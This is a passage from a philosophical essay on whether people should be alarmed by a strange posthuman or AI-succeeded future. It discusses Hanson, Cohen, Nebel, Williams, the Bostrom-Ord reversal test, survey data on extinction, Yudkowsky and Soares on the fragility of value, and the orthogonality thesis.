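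Hanson's reasons are evolutionary. He explains in *AI is Acceleration* that until a few centuries ago most cultures were well adapted to their surroundings, because there were many of them, the badly adapted ones tended to fail, people were reluctant to change, and their environments changed slowly. Business still faces strong competition, but love, friendship, parenting and government do not, and in those areas cultures have become fewer and more alike while changing much faster. Cultures now change in ways that make them less able to survive, which Hanson calls cultural drift. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* summarises his warning that the present world order will probably collapse unless it changes course radically, and that something more adaptive will replace it.

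Falling fertility is part of Hanson's argument, which readers have found hard to follow. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts that the decline will last long enough for the Amish and Mennonites to dominate within two centuries. The commenter says that a lot can happen in 50 or 100 years, and that those communities might become more liberal as they grow.

Hanson's alarm is compatible with his tolerance of strange descendants, because he objects to values that lead a culture to die out, whether those values are familiar or strange. But a culture could survive without being good. In the whimper Nick Bostrom described, the most competitive minds inherit the future because they have given up everything people value. Hanson expects a better outcome because he thinks love, laughter, law and play persist by being useful. If he is wrong, adaptation might preserve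 very little that he would consider worthwhile.

Hanson's remedies also involve steering values. In *The End of Culture* he recommends learning to manage cultures, adopting more competent systems of government, and changing people's values so that they care more about adaptation. He is a little more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. If roughly human-level AIs arrive before civilisation falls, people may let capitalism shape the culture of AIs more than they let it shape their own, and competition could then end the drift. He worries that people might prevent this by loving AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or by hating them too much.

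Hanson also has an undemanding standard for the outcome. In an Info-Tech interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says that he does not much mind whether the future shares his culture. He wants it to contain a great many more lives, each about as content or meaningful as most human lives have been. When Mowshowitz pressed him about a universe of paperclips, Hanson called the idea implausible but admitted that such vast uniformity would disappoint him. He bases this standard on what he values now and does not claim that it binds every possible mind, so if premise 3 ruled out Yudkowsky's alarm, it would also rule out Hanson's hope. Hanson and Yudkowsky would both regret a universe of paperclips, but they disagree about how likely it is and how much control over our descendants would be justified to prevent it.

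## Is attachment to humanity as it is a good reason for alarm?

The case against alarm depends partly on the premise that people have no good reason to judge the future by what they now have or value. Some philosophers reject this premise. They think anyone who has something valuable has a reason to keep it, even if something equally good could replace it. If so, people may have a reason to keep humanity even if it is no better than what might follow it.

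### Keeping valuable things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this view its best-known defence in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which describes a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when the replacement would be more valuable. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's main example, in which someone must destroy a fine statue to make a somewhat better one. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily makes this exchange wrongly treats the old statue as only a container for beauty. Valuing it properly means caring about the statue itself, and not just about how much beauty the world contains.

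Cohen adds that people can value a thing for its special relation to them, as someone might prize a grandparent's watch. He also thinks they must accept some things as given, because they cannot and should not shape everything to their wishes. In a passage quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he calls conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things.

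*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job ten children and twice as many animals as before. Even if the new family is as good as the old one, Job has reason to wish he had kept the old one.

*Philosophy, et cetera* agrees that nobody would want even better relationships with different people, but attributes this to love, which distorts our preferences in a way that is fortunate, though not strictly rational. Cohen's principle is bolder because it also covers valuable things that nobody is personally attached to. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, offers another explanation, that a thing's historical significance can be part of its value. A new statue has no history, so it may be worth less than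 it seems, and even people who care only about results could prefer the old one. This supports keeping humanity as it is only a little, because posthumans descended from us would belong to the same history.

Nebel thinks Cohen's principle is too broad. A pleasant sensation is valuable in itself, but nobody has a reason to prolong it when a better one could replace it. The principle also favours whatever happens to exist now. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, becomes a Christian rock label. A conservative would surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep the label if it has some value of its own.

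That feature is awkward for Cohen, but it helps to answer the argument about our ancestors. If reasons to preserve things depend on what exists at the time, the ancient Greeks had a reason to keep the valuable parts of their world, we have a reason to keep the valuable parts of ours, and strange future beings will have a reason to keep theirs. It need not be irrational to prefer whichever world one lives in. Nebel points out that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman treat such preferences as relative to a starting point, and a person who has only one starting point at a time need not contradict themselves. We can therefore be glad that the Greeks did not keep their world as it was and still have a reason to protect what we love, and future people may likewise be right to be glad that we failed to preserve ours.

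### Attachments that reach into the future

Samuel Scheffler bases conservatism on what people actually value. In Nebel's reconstruction, valuing something partly means seeing oneself as having reasons to preserve it, and those reasons are real if the thing deserves to be valued. Valuing also involves attachment, and people can be attached only to what they are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with posthumans, so nobody can yet value them as they value their friends, their language or their city. This would explain why people favour existing humans without supposing that posthumans would be less worthy of being valued.

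In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our existing attachments, not from a duty to promote the good. Because later generations would have to carry on the things we love, he wants the chain of human generations to continue indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish.

Scheffler's view does not account for people who lack the attachment. Nebel does not value opera, but thinks it would be wrong to let it perish if he could easily save it. Likewise, indifference to humanity would not by itself remove every reason to preserve it. Nebel therefore proposes a third kind of conservatism, on which we have a reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and continuing to exist is good for it.

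If someone kills Ann to make room for Beth, who would have a slightly better life, Ann loses the rest of her life. If Ann lives and Beth is never born, Beth loses nothing, because she never exists. This is a strong objection to killing people now to create better beings, and it applies however wonderful those beings would be.

The objection is harder to extend from persons to humanity. Humanity would have to be worth caring about for its own sake, in addition to its members, and remaining human would have to be good for it. Nebel is inclined to think that artworks, ecosystems and friendships can have a good of their own, so he might accept that humanity has one too. But if later generations gradually became posthuman, it would be unclear whether humanity had ended or matured.

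### Loyalty to the species

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends a more openly partial attitude. He denies that humans have any importance to the universe, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. But humans are important to humans, and he sees nothing mistaken in that.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer considers this attitude a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that the two have different structures. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom thought that "he's black" was enough, so they invented supposed facts about intelligence or character. People who hear that human beings are in a burning building try to rescue them for that reason alone, without a theory of human superiority. Williams admits that this difference does not prove that favouring humans is justified. He also doubts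 that anyone could live by the impartial alternative, because he thinks that if we felt all the suffering in the world as vividly as our own, we would want to annihilate the planet.

Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens arrive. In one version they are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, with what look like worms seething on their faces, and they want to live very close to us. In another they look fairly pleasant and have been far more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to destruction, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

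Williams expects utilitarians to collaborate with these aliens, while others resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to the same loyalty to their species that he thinks people already rely on whenever they give humans special consideration. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?", a line quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

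Loyalty to the species may not be what makes the example powerful. If a committee of wise humans planned to remove everyone else's prejudices and peculiarities without asking, most people would object to that too. Much of the resistance to the aliens may therefore come from a wish for self-government. If humanity freely asked the aliens to make the same changes, fewer people would feel bound to resist, and any remaining resistance would be a better measure of loyalty to the species. Even then, people could resist without believing that the aliens' lives were worthless or that their society was worse than human society.

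### A human nature, or a human way of life

Critics of human enhancement usually want to preserve something more specific than the species. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, wants to preserve the natural shape of a human life, including procreation, ageing and death. He argues that awareness of death helps people take life seriously, and that revulsion at some technologies can express wisdom they cannot fully put into words. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends human nature, by which he means the typical human characteristics that come from genes. He thinks equal rights depend on this shared nature, and fears that equality would not survive if some people engineered themselves to be superior.

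Fukuyama's argument is partly a prediction, so it would be much weaker if humans and posthumans could live under laws that protected both. Kass needs to explain why death would be worth keeping if people could avoid it. Those who wanted a natural lifespan could still choose one, although they might find that harder than having no choice.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He thinks some values are relative to a species, and he wants to preserve the human way of valuing. A posthuman life may be very good for a posthuman, but a human may have no reason to want it, because becoming posthuman could cut people off from the experiences and relationships that give their lives meaning.

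Agar worries that acquaintance with posthuman life might change a person's values instead of revealing them. This conflicts with Bostrom's use of David Lewis's theory, on which people's values are the things they would want to want if they knew those things fully. Agar's worry is a good reason for a person to hesitate before an irreversible change. It is a weaker reason to stop a later generation from being born with different values, since those people would not lose a way of life they once had.

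The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the broadest plea for keeping humanity human in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He thinks this should be as central an aim as reducing existential risk. A future civilisation passes his "Shakespeare Test" if it still reflects parts of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate it. Hoel would welcome people who settled the galaxy and lived healthily into their hundreds, and he thinks even people who had eliminated death might pass. He rejects a world of arrogant designer people, a world run by machines that feel nothing, and a single mind that absorbs everyone else's. The beings of the opening case would almost certainly fail the test, since they have no families or music and could hardly make sense of *King Lear*.

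Passing the test does not make a future good. Hoel admits that a human future would contain racism and might contain another holocaust. One reader replied that short-sighted selfishness is also part of being human, and that making humanity less human might be the best hope of saving it. Hoel also says we cannot make moral judgements about inhuman futures, yet he calls them horrors. He could reconcile these claims by saying the horror is what we would lose, but that would give us no reason to think badly of the beings who came afterwards.

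These proposals can lead to opposite verdicts on the same future. Suppose that conscious uploads still fall in love, quarrel with their parents and perform *King Lear*. They would pass Hoel's test, but they would have abandoned the bodies and genes on which Fukuyama's idea of human nature depends. Now suppose that people keep their present bodies and genes but spend their lives in drugged contentment, as in *Brave New World*. A defender of the biological species would see no loss, but Hoel thinks such people have lost human relationships and ways of living. Anyone who is alarmed on humanity's behalf therefore has to say which of these things matters.

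### The reversal tests

The main challenge to all these views is that people may favour what exists simply because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey in which electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service at the higher price.

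In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap, but about 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord concede that these students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. They are concerned with people who judge that a change would have worse consequences, but who make that judgement really because it is a change.

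Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to any quantity that could go up or down. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe and affordable method. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to lower it instead. Hardly anyone thinks so, but a critic who rejects both changes must believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Very few possible levels are optimal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were. A critic who cannot explain the coincidence has reason to suspect status quo bias.

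Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that the critic might give:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** This may be true of the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favoured reproduction rather than happiness, and it did so in a world without books. Larger brains also used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, and both problems are now less serious.
- **Changing would cost too much.** Schools might need new curricula and games might need new rules. But people would pay these costs once, while the benefits would be permanent.
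- **The results are too uncertain.** The uncertainty includes unexpected benefits. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, deciding whether to become as intelligent as we are. They could not have foreseen literature or humour. Greater intelligence might also help people to avert other dangers.
- **Nobody benefits from being replaced by someone cleverer.** But existing people could enhance themselves, or benefit from the inventions and care of more capable children. A very large enhancement might turn a person into somebody else, although children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody considers that bad for them.

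Some objections pass the test. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes and buildings for no obvious gain. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose. He seems to think that parents already control their children too much, so he wants them to have less control and does not claim that the present level is best.

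*Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics with a foreword by Kass, suggested that a much longer life might lose some of its worth. The council noted that this might be a reason to shorten lives, but said only that it would not favour doing so. Bostrom and Ord think it should have explained why.

They devised a second test for critics who appeal to the costs and risks of change. Imagine that a chemical poisons the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. People should surely take it. Many years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the disaster. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this.

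People who agree with both judgements accept that higher intelligence is a good outcome, even after allowing for the risks and the difficulty of adjusting. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for using the therapy would be strong even if nobody had poisoned the water. The double reversal test works because there are two ways to preserve the status quo, by keeping intelligence at its present level or by leaving things alone. In the story it is impossible to do both, and hardly anyone insists on keeping intelligence at its present level.

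One weakness of the test is that poisoning people is wrong for reasons other than its effect on average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the scenarios may differ in such ways and limit their conclusion to consequences. Within that limit, the test is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the world would be worse if people were slightly cleverer.

### A reasonable bias

Nebel replies that favouring the existing state of affairs can be rational if there is a deeper reason for it, and thinks that Cohen supplies one. Raising or lowering intelligence might damage something valuable that exists now, such as a culture's way of life. A critic could therefore oppose both changes without believing that the present level is the best one. The reason to keep valuable things would apply at any level, so the critic's position does not depend on a coincidence. Nebel considers this only a partial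 defence, since the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the loss.

The poisoned water example gives some idea of how much other considerations may outweigh the conservative reason. By the time the poison disappears, people have lived for years at the old level of intelligence and built their lives around it. If preserving those lives exactly as they were mattered a great deal, there would be a strong reason to prevent the recovery, but few people would see one. The conservative reason therefore seems weak when the change is small, probably because families, friendships and music would all survive it.

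A change on the scale of the opening case is different because it would eliminate those things. Bostrom and Ord also admit in a footnote that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since an optimum is less surprising within a wide range of levels. The test is harder to apply to a strange future because such a future differs from the present in many ways at once, and it is unclear what the opposite of a change like abandoning music would be. So the tests are least reliable for the changes to which attachment is most relevant.

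Bostrom and Ord try to reach large changes through a series of small ones. They imagine repeated poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today, and ask at what point anyone should have refused the therapy or blocked the recovery. The question is difficult, but a series of improvements may not add up to an improvement overall. Nebel discusses the philosopher Larry Temkin's doubts that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Two years of terrible torture may seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, and so on through many steps, yet a very long life with a trivial, permanent irritation seems better than one with two years of torture. Temkin's view is controversial, but even without it, each step might destroy a little of what people love while the benefits became smaller.

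Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, develop Cohen's remarks into a new argument against enhancement, but conclude that his remarks do not justify a sweeping objection. They think his view might even favour enhancements that help preserve valuable human features. For example, a treatment that prevented dementia would change human biology to keep a person's memories and relationships.

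*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) gives a simpler basis for the bias. People become attached to things in their lives, and severing those attachments is painful. This makes conservatism easy to defend but reduces its scope. If a tradition faded so slowly that everyone who loved it had died before it ended, the pain would be slight, though Cohen would still see a reason to regret the loss.

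### What people say about extinction

Psychologists have studied whether people mind the end of humanity itself or mainly the deaths it would involve. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Fewer people die in the step from 80 to 100 per cent, so someone who thinks that difference is greater considers extinction "uniquely bad" for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

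Some participants read a version about zebras instead of humans, or about sterilisation instead of death. Others read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a "utopia" version, the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way.

Participants who considered extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

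| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Sterilisation | 47 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Zebras | 44 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Long-term reminder | 50 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Utopia | 77 per cent | 67 per cent |

The difference between the basic and sterilisation versions was not statistically significant in the US sample. Among 196 Oxford students, 37 per cent considered extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77 per cent in the utopia version. In a small group of people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, most considered it uniquely bad in either version (24 of 28, and 35 of 37).

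Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future, but care about its quality when they think about it. This suggests that hope makes extinction seem worse, as it should if the two belong on the same scale. But participants given the utopia version, unlike those given the basic version, also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Some of the increase may therefore have come from attachment to that culture rather than from concern for the happiness of future people. The imagined utopia was also a familiar human world without war or sadness, so we can learn little from it about how people would judge a good future full of strange beings.

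More recent surveys suggest that both kinds of reason matter. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither. In two US samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in China. Between 7 and 9 per cent in each sample said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first fits Cohen and Scheffler well, since it concerns achievements that already exist.

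People were less sure how much this should matter in practice. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of the first US sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When the second US sample ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

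None of these questions mentioned posthumans, and a person who hears that no human being will ever live again may picture an empty planet. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) comes closer to the subject by studying attitudes to mind uploading. The most hesitant participants were those who believed in an afterlife and felt most strongly that they mattered in the grand scheme of the universe. The study could not determine why these attitudes go together. Fear of novelty may not explain everyone's dislike of the posthuman future, because some people may think uploading threatens something they already have, such as a soul.

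### From the cause of a fear to its justification

Even if psychologists discovered that people fear strange futures because evolution made them wary of outsiders, that would not show that strange futures are safe. Evolution probably also made people wary of snakes, and some snakes are venomous. Inferring that a belief or preference is unjustified merely from its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

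Nebel makes this point with traffic laws. Perhaps the legislators who first made people drive on the left had no reason to prefer that side. Their successors still have a reason to keep the rule, since changing it would be expensive and dangerous. In the same way, people may have acquired their love of music or of their own species by accident and still have good reasons to protect what they love.

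The cause of the fear does matter if the fear is the only evidence that a future is bad, since good and bad futures may frighten people equally, as Hanson's observations of his audiences suggest. But someone who says a certain future would have no families is giving a reason other than fear. Others can check whether the claim is true and ask whether families are worth keeping without considering why that person is afraid.

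People can also become attached to things that do not deserve it. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who live under domination sometimes adapt their desires to it. A woman whose husband controls her life may come to prefer the arrangement. Nebel thinks her preference carries no weight, because being dominated is bad for her even if she has grown used to it. Defenders of humanity as it is therefore have to be selective. They can appeal to friendship and music, but cruelty and disease are not worth keeping just because they have always been part of human life.

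### How far attachment reaches

Cohen's principle is meant to apply even when the replacement would be more valuable, so it cannot show that the replacement would be worse, let alone worthless. Job's regret for his first children is not evidence against the value of the second ten. The second observer in the opening case may be right to mourn families and music, but that does not make the strange beings' health, happiness or unnamed pursuits any less valuable. To show that such lives lack value, the observer would have to examine them.

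Attachment can still support a good deal of caution. It is a reason to refuse to sacrifice living people for better successors, to protect languages and institutions that rapid change might destroy, and to accommodate people who do not want enhancement. It is also a reason to prefer adding new kinds of beings to replacing humans with them. If posthumans settled other worlds while humans continued to live as they wished on Earth, most of what Cohen, Scheffler and Williams want to protect could survive.

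The strength of these reasons depends on what people would gain by setting them aside. Creating a slightly more talented species would be a poor reason to end ours, but ending all disease and misery would be a much better reason to accept some loss. Cohen doesn't say how much loss a given gain would justify. How change happens also matters. If a government or a machine abolished families next year, alarm would be justified because people would lose families they love. If people gave up family life by choice over a thousand years, perhaps nobody would ever lose a family they wanted to keep. Attachment gives us a reason to regret that prospect, but a much weaker reason to stop it.

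## Does alarm assume values that hold for every possible mind?

Attachment can explain why people would mourn families and music, but many of those most alarmed about AI also expect the future to be almost worthless. To critics this sounds like a claim to know what is valuable for every possible mind, and premise 4 of the case against alarm is that nobody has shown that such values exist. The best-known argument for expecting an almost worthless future comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it doesn't assume that they do.

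### One missing value

Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals, such as a wish to be consistent. Yudkowsky calls value fragile because human values have many components, and losing just one can ruin the whole.

His main example is boredom. Suppose designers give a powerful AI nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition. The AI finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time in every part of the universe it can reach. By its own standards it has made no mistake, since any other experience would be worse.

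Other omissions would be as bad. An AI might value the feelings that people enjoy but not the real events those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Or it might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible. He doesn't think every omission would be fatal, but he thinks more than one would be.

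One objection is that any successful mind would get bored, because a mind that never tries anything new misses better options. Yudkowsky replies that trying new things is useful only up to a point. A person who moves to a new town should try several restaurants, since they can return to a good one for years. But someone who cared only about the quality of each meal would stop looking once they were unlikely to find a better dish, and would then order the same one every night. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is a peculiarity of how they evolved. His reply is strongest for a single AI without rivals. If competitors kept changing the environment, exploration would remain useful, though perhaps not in a form people would admire.

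The word "inheritance" makes the claim sound more parochial than it is. *In Praise of Boredom*, also by Yudkowsky, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. It says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, but that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". Such aliens would have inherited nothing from us. The beings in the opening case could pass the same test, since they are happy and nothing in their description rules out sympathy or a love of variety.

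### Strange worlds and empty ones

Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares often hears that he is biased towards human values. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he answers that he would count a future full of artificial or alien minds having fun in ways he could barely understand as a win. He distinguishes his selfish desires, such as his preference for vanilla ice cream, from inclusive ones, such as his wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should get their alien satisfactions. He wants AIs to share his inclusive desires, and thinks his critics mistake this for wanting AIs to like vanilla.

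The critics may share those inclusive desires, but Soares thinks they wrongly expect any intelligent mind to acquire them. He says of the dream of a universe that welcomes every kind of mind that "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". People might think fondly of an alien ant-queen and hope that her wishes come true, but that would not make her think fondly of people.

In a longer essay, Soares says that the best possible future would probably look unrecognisably alien, and he wants humanity to build, become and befriend new sorts of minds. He expects present methods of building AI to produce a wasteland in which matter has been rearranged into some pointless pattern, rather than a "wondrously alien future". If humans survive but never build superintelligence, he thinks there is roughly an 80% chance of a utopia of some kind. He still calls that future a huge tragedy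 compared with what superintelligence could make possible, which a traditionalist would be unlikely to say.

Soares ranks possible rulers of the future by how good he expects the results to be. He puts humans helped by a friendly superintelligence first, then humans without one, then a randomly chosen alien species, and last an AI whose makers failed to give it good values. He ranks the aliens above such an AI because evolution shaped both them and us, so their values are more likely to overlap with ours. He admits that overlap could also make things worse, since a species that cares about conscious experience might enjoy cruelty. The ranking depends on guesses about what these minds would do, so someone who shared all of Soares's values could still reject it.

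Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares claims that the AI is mistaken about what is valuable. Robin Hanson once asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we call evolution's path fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. A person can likewise judge a future by values they hold, and would still hold after reflection, without claiming that every mind must accept them. They can also act to prevent a harm without attributing a moral error to its cause, as parents do when they vaccinate their children against measles.

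This position accepts premise 4 and rejects premise 3. It also differs from traditionalism, because some things people value, such as discovery and freedom, would change the world a great deal.

### How fragile is value?

The general argument for fragility extends Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Two slightly different goals may recommend the same actions in ordinary life. But an extremely powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of possibilities, and the option that scores highest on one goal may score no better than a random option on the other. Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander. A passenger can take either the Red Line or the Green Line between two stations in the San Francisco Bay Area, but after that the lines end up on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers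 similarly agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone sing hymns for ever.

Carlsmith does not think this proves that an optimiser's values must be exactly right. He cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual kinds of small difference, since removing boredom or consciousness deletes a whole component. Leaving the flour out of bread ruins it, while using slightly less salt does not, and it is unclear which of these is more like an AI having a slightly wrong idea of kindness.

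If very small differences in values were enough to destroy all value, people would also have to fear one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeated its best experiences, or with people living in simulations, and by Yudkowsky's standard these friends threaten everything of value. A person who applied this reasoning consistently would not trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values might change slightly after reading a good book. Hanson's complaint that the case against AI proves too much applies fully to this extreme version of it.

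Yudkowsky could reply that humans would come to agree on values after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But if a future can be good despite some differences in values, then some AIs with imperfect values might also produce good futures. The argument that value is fragile is therefore much stronger when a component of value is missing than when values are slightly distorted.

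### Six traits and a coin flip

John David Pressman, a writer on AI, has tried to estimate the danger by giving a rough probability that any AI successors to humanity would have each of the traits that make a future worth having. One such trait is avoiding "wireheading", which means tampering with one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for.

| Trait | Probability | Pressman's main reason |
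|---|---|---|
| The AIs are conscious | 80 per cent | Language models generally seem to think that there is something it is like to be them |
| There are other AIs to care about | 90 per cent | Distances between stars would split even a single AI into separate minds |
| They care about one another | 99 per cent | AIs that want to have fun would want to have it together |
| They get bored | 90 per cent | Useful agents need a way to break out of repetitive loops |
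| They avoid wireheading | 80 per cent | Developers meet this problem early and must solve it to build capable agents |
| They keep seeking new things to learn | 90 per cent | Successful agents already tend to do this |

Pressman multiplies the six figures and gets about 0.46, which he calls "basically a coinflip". He lowers the estimate to about one third because the list leaves out other things people might want. He gives 50 per cent to a seventh trait, a sense of having free will, but leaves it out of the product because he doesn't think a good future requires it. Including it would have halved the result to 0.23.

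As with More's eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, multiplying the chances assumes that the items are independent, and some of these traits clearly are not. Pressman himself thinks that whether AIs care about one another depends largely on whether they want to have fun. But this has a limited effect on the estimate, because if the six figures are right, the chance that all the traits occur together must be between 29 and 80 per cent, however they are connected. It is 80 per cent if the failures overlap as much as possible, and 29 per cent if they never overlap, since the six chances of failure add up to 71 per cent. Pressman's estimate of one third is near the bottom of this range, so connections between the traits are more likely to make it too pessimistic than too optimistic.

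Whether the failures are independent matters far more for his other calculation. Pressman estimates the chance of a future in which nothing of value survives by multiplying the six probabilities of failure, which gives 4 in 10 million. If the failures tend to occur together, the true figure could be as high as 1 per cent, 25,000 times greater.

That second calculation also assumes that a future keeps some value unless all six traits are missing, whereas Yudkowsky thinks losing one may be enough to make it nearly worthless. On Pressman's own figures, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one trait is missing, so if any single loss is enough, the future is more likely than not to be nearly worthless. But if each trait contributes a sixth of the future's value, whatever happens to the others, the expected value is 88 per cent of the maximum, and the future will probably be very good. Connections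 between the traits don't change that expected value. As with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of flourishing, most of the disagreement is about whether the components of value multiply or add.

One of Pressman's readers objected that an AI could have all these traits and still want nothing but paperclips. This is right, because the list mostly describes how a mind works and leaves its goals open. But such a future might not be worthless. Yudkowsky told the interviewer Daniel Faggella that he wants "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", and a society of affectionate, curious beings who love paperclips would seem to fit that description.

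### Could a cleverer mind find moral truth?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. A realist can therefore base alarm on values that hold for every mind, which Yudkowsky does not do, and can say that a universe of cruelty would be bad even if every mind in it approved. But realism can also undermine alarm, because minds much more intelligent than ours might discover more moral truths, just as they might discover more mathematical ones. If we recoiled from the world they had made, the most likely explanation might be that they had understood something we had not. One reader of Soares hopes that any AI able to reflect would come to see that the positive experiences of sentient beings are the only thing inherently worth striving for.

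Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

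The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could believe that killing people is wrong and feel no inclination to stop. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an AI might have a stronger desire that always outweighs them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that the first possibility depends on the assumption that designers could give an AI final goals stable and powerful enough to override everything else.

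Derek Parfit's example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference" shows how someone can reason well and still want something absurd. The man cares about his pains and pleasures normally, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could be excellent at planning. A superintelligence might similarly lack whatever faculty people use to recognise moral reasons.

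Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence is useful for someone worried about AI, because planning ability is enough to make an agent dangerous. It can make his thesis look true by definition, though, since it excludes any part of reason that might conflict with a strange goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as theoretical models and as physical systems. Ordinary navigation software makes the idea plausible, since the same method finds the best route to a hospital or a cliff. An opponent would have to show that minds are different, perhaps because, as the philosopher Robert Brandom holds, thinking already involves answering to norms.

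The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to give a superintelligence. Citing the thesis as proof that AI will have terrible goals is therefore the opposite mistake to assuming that AI will be wise.

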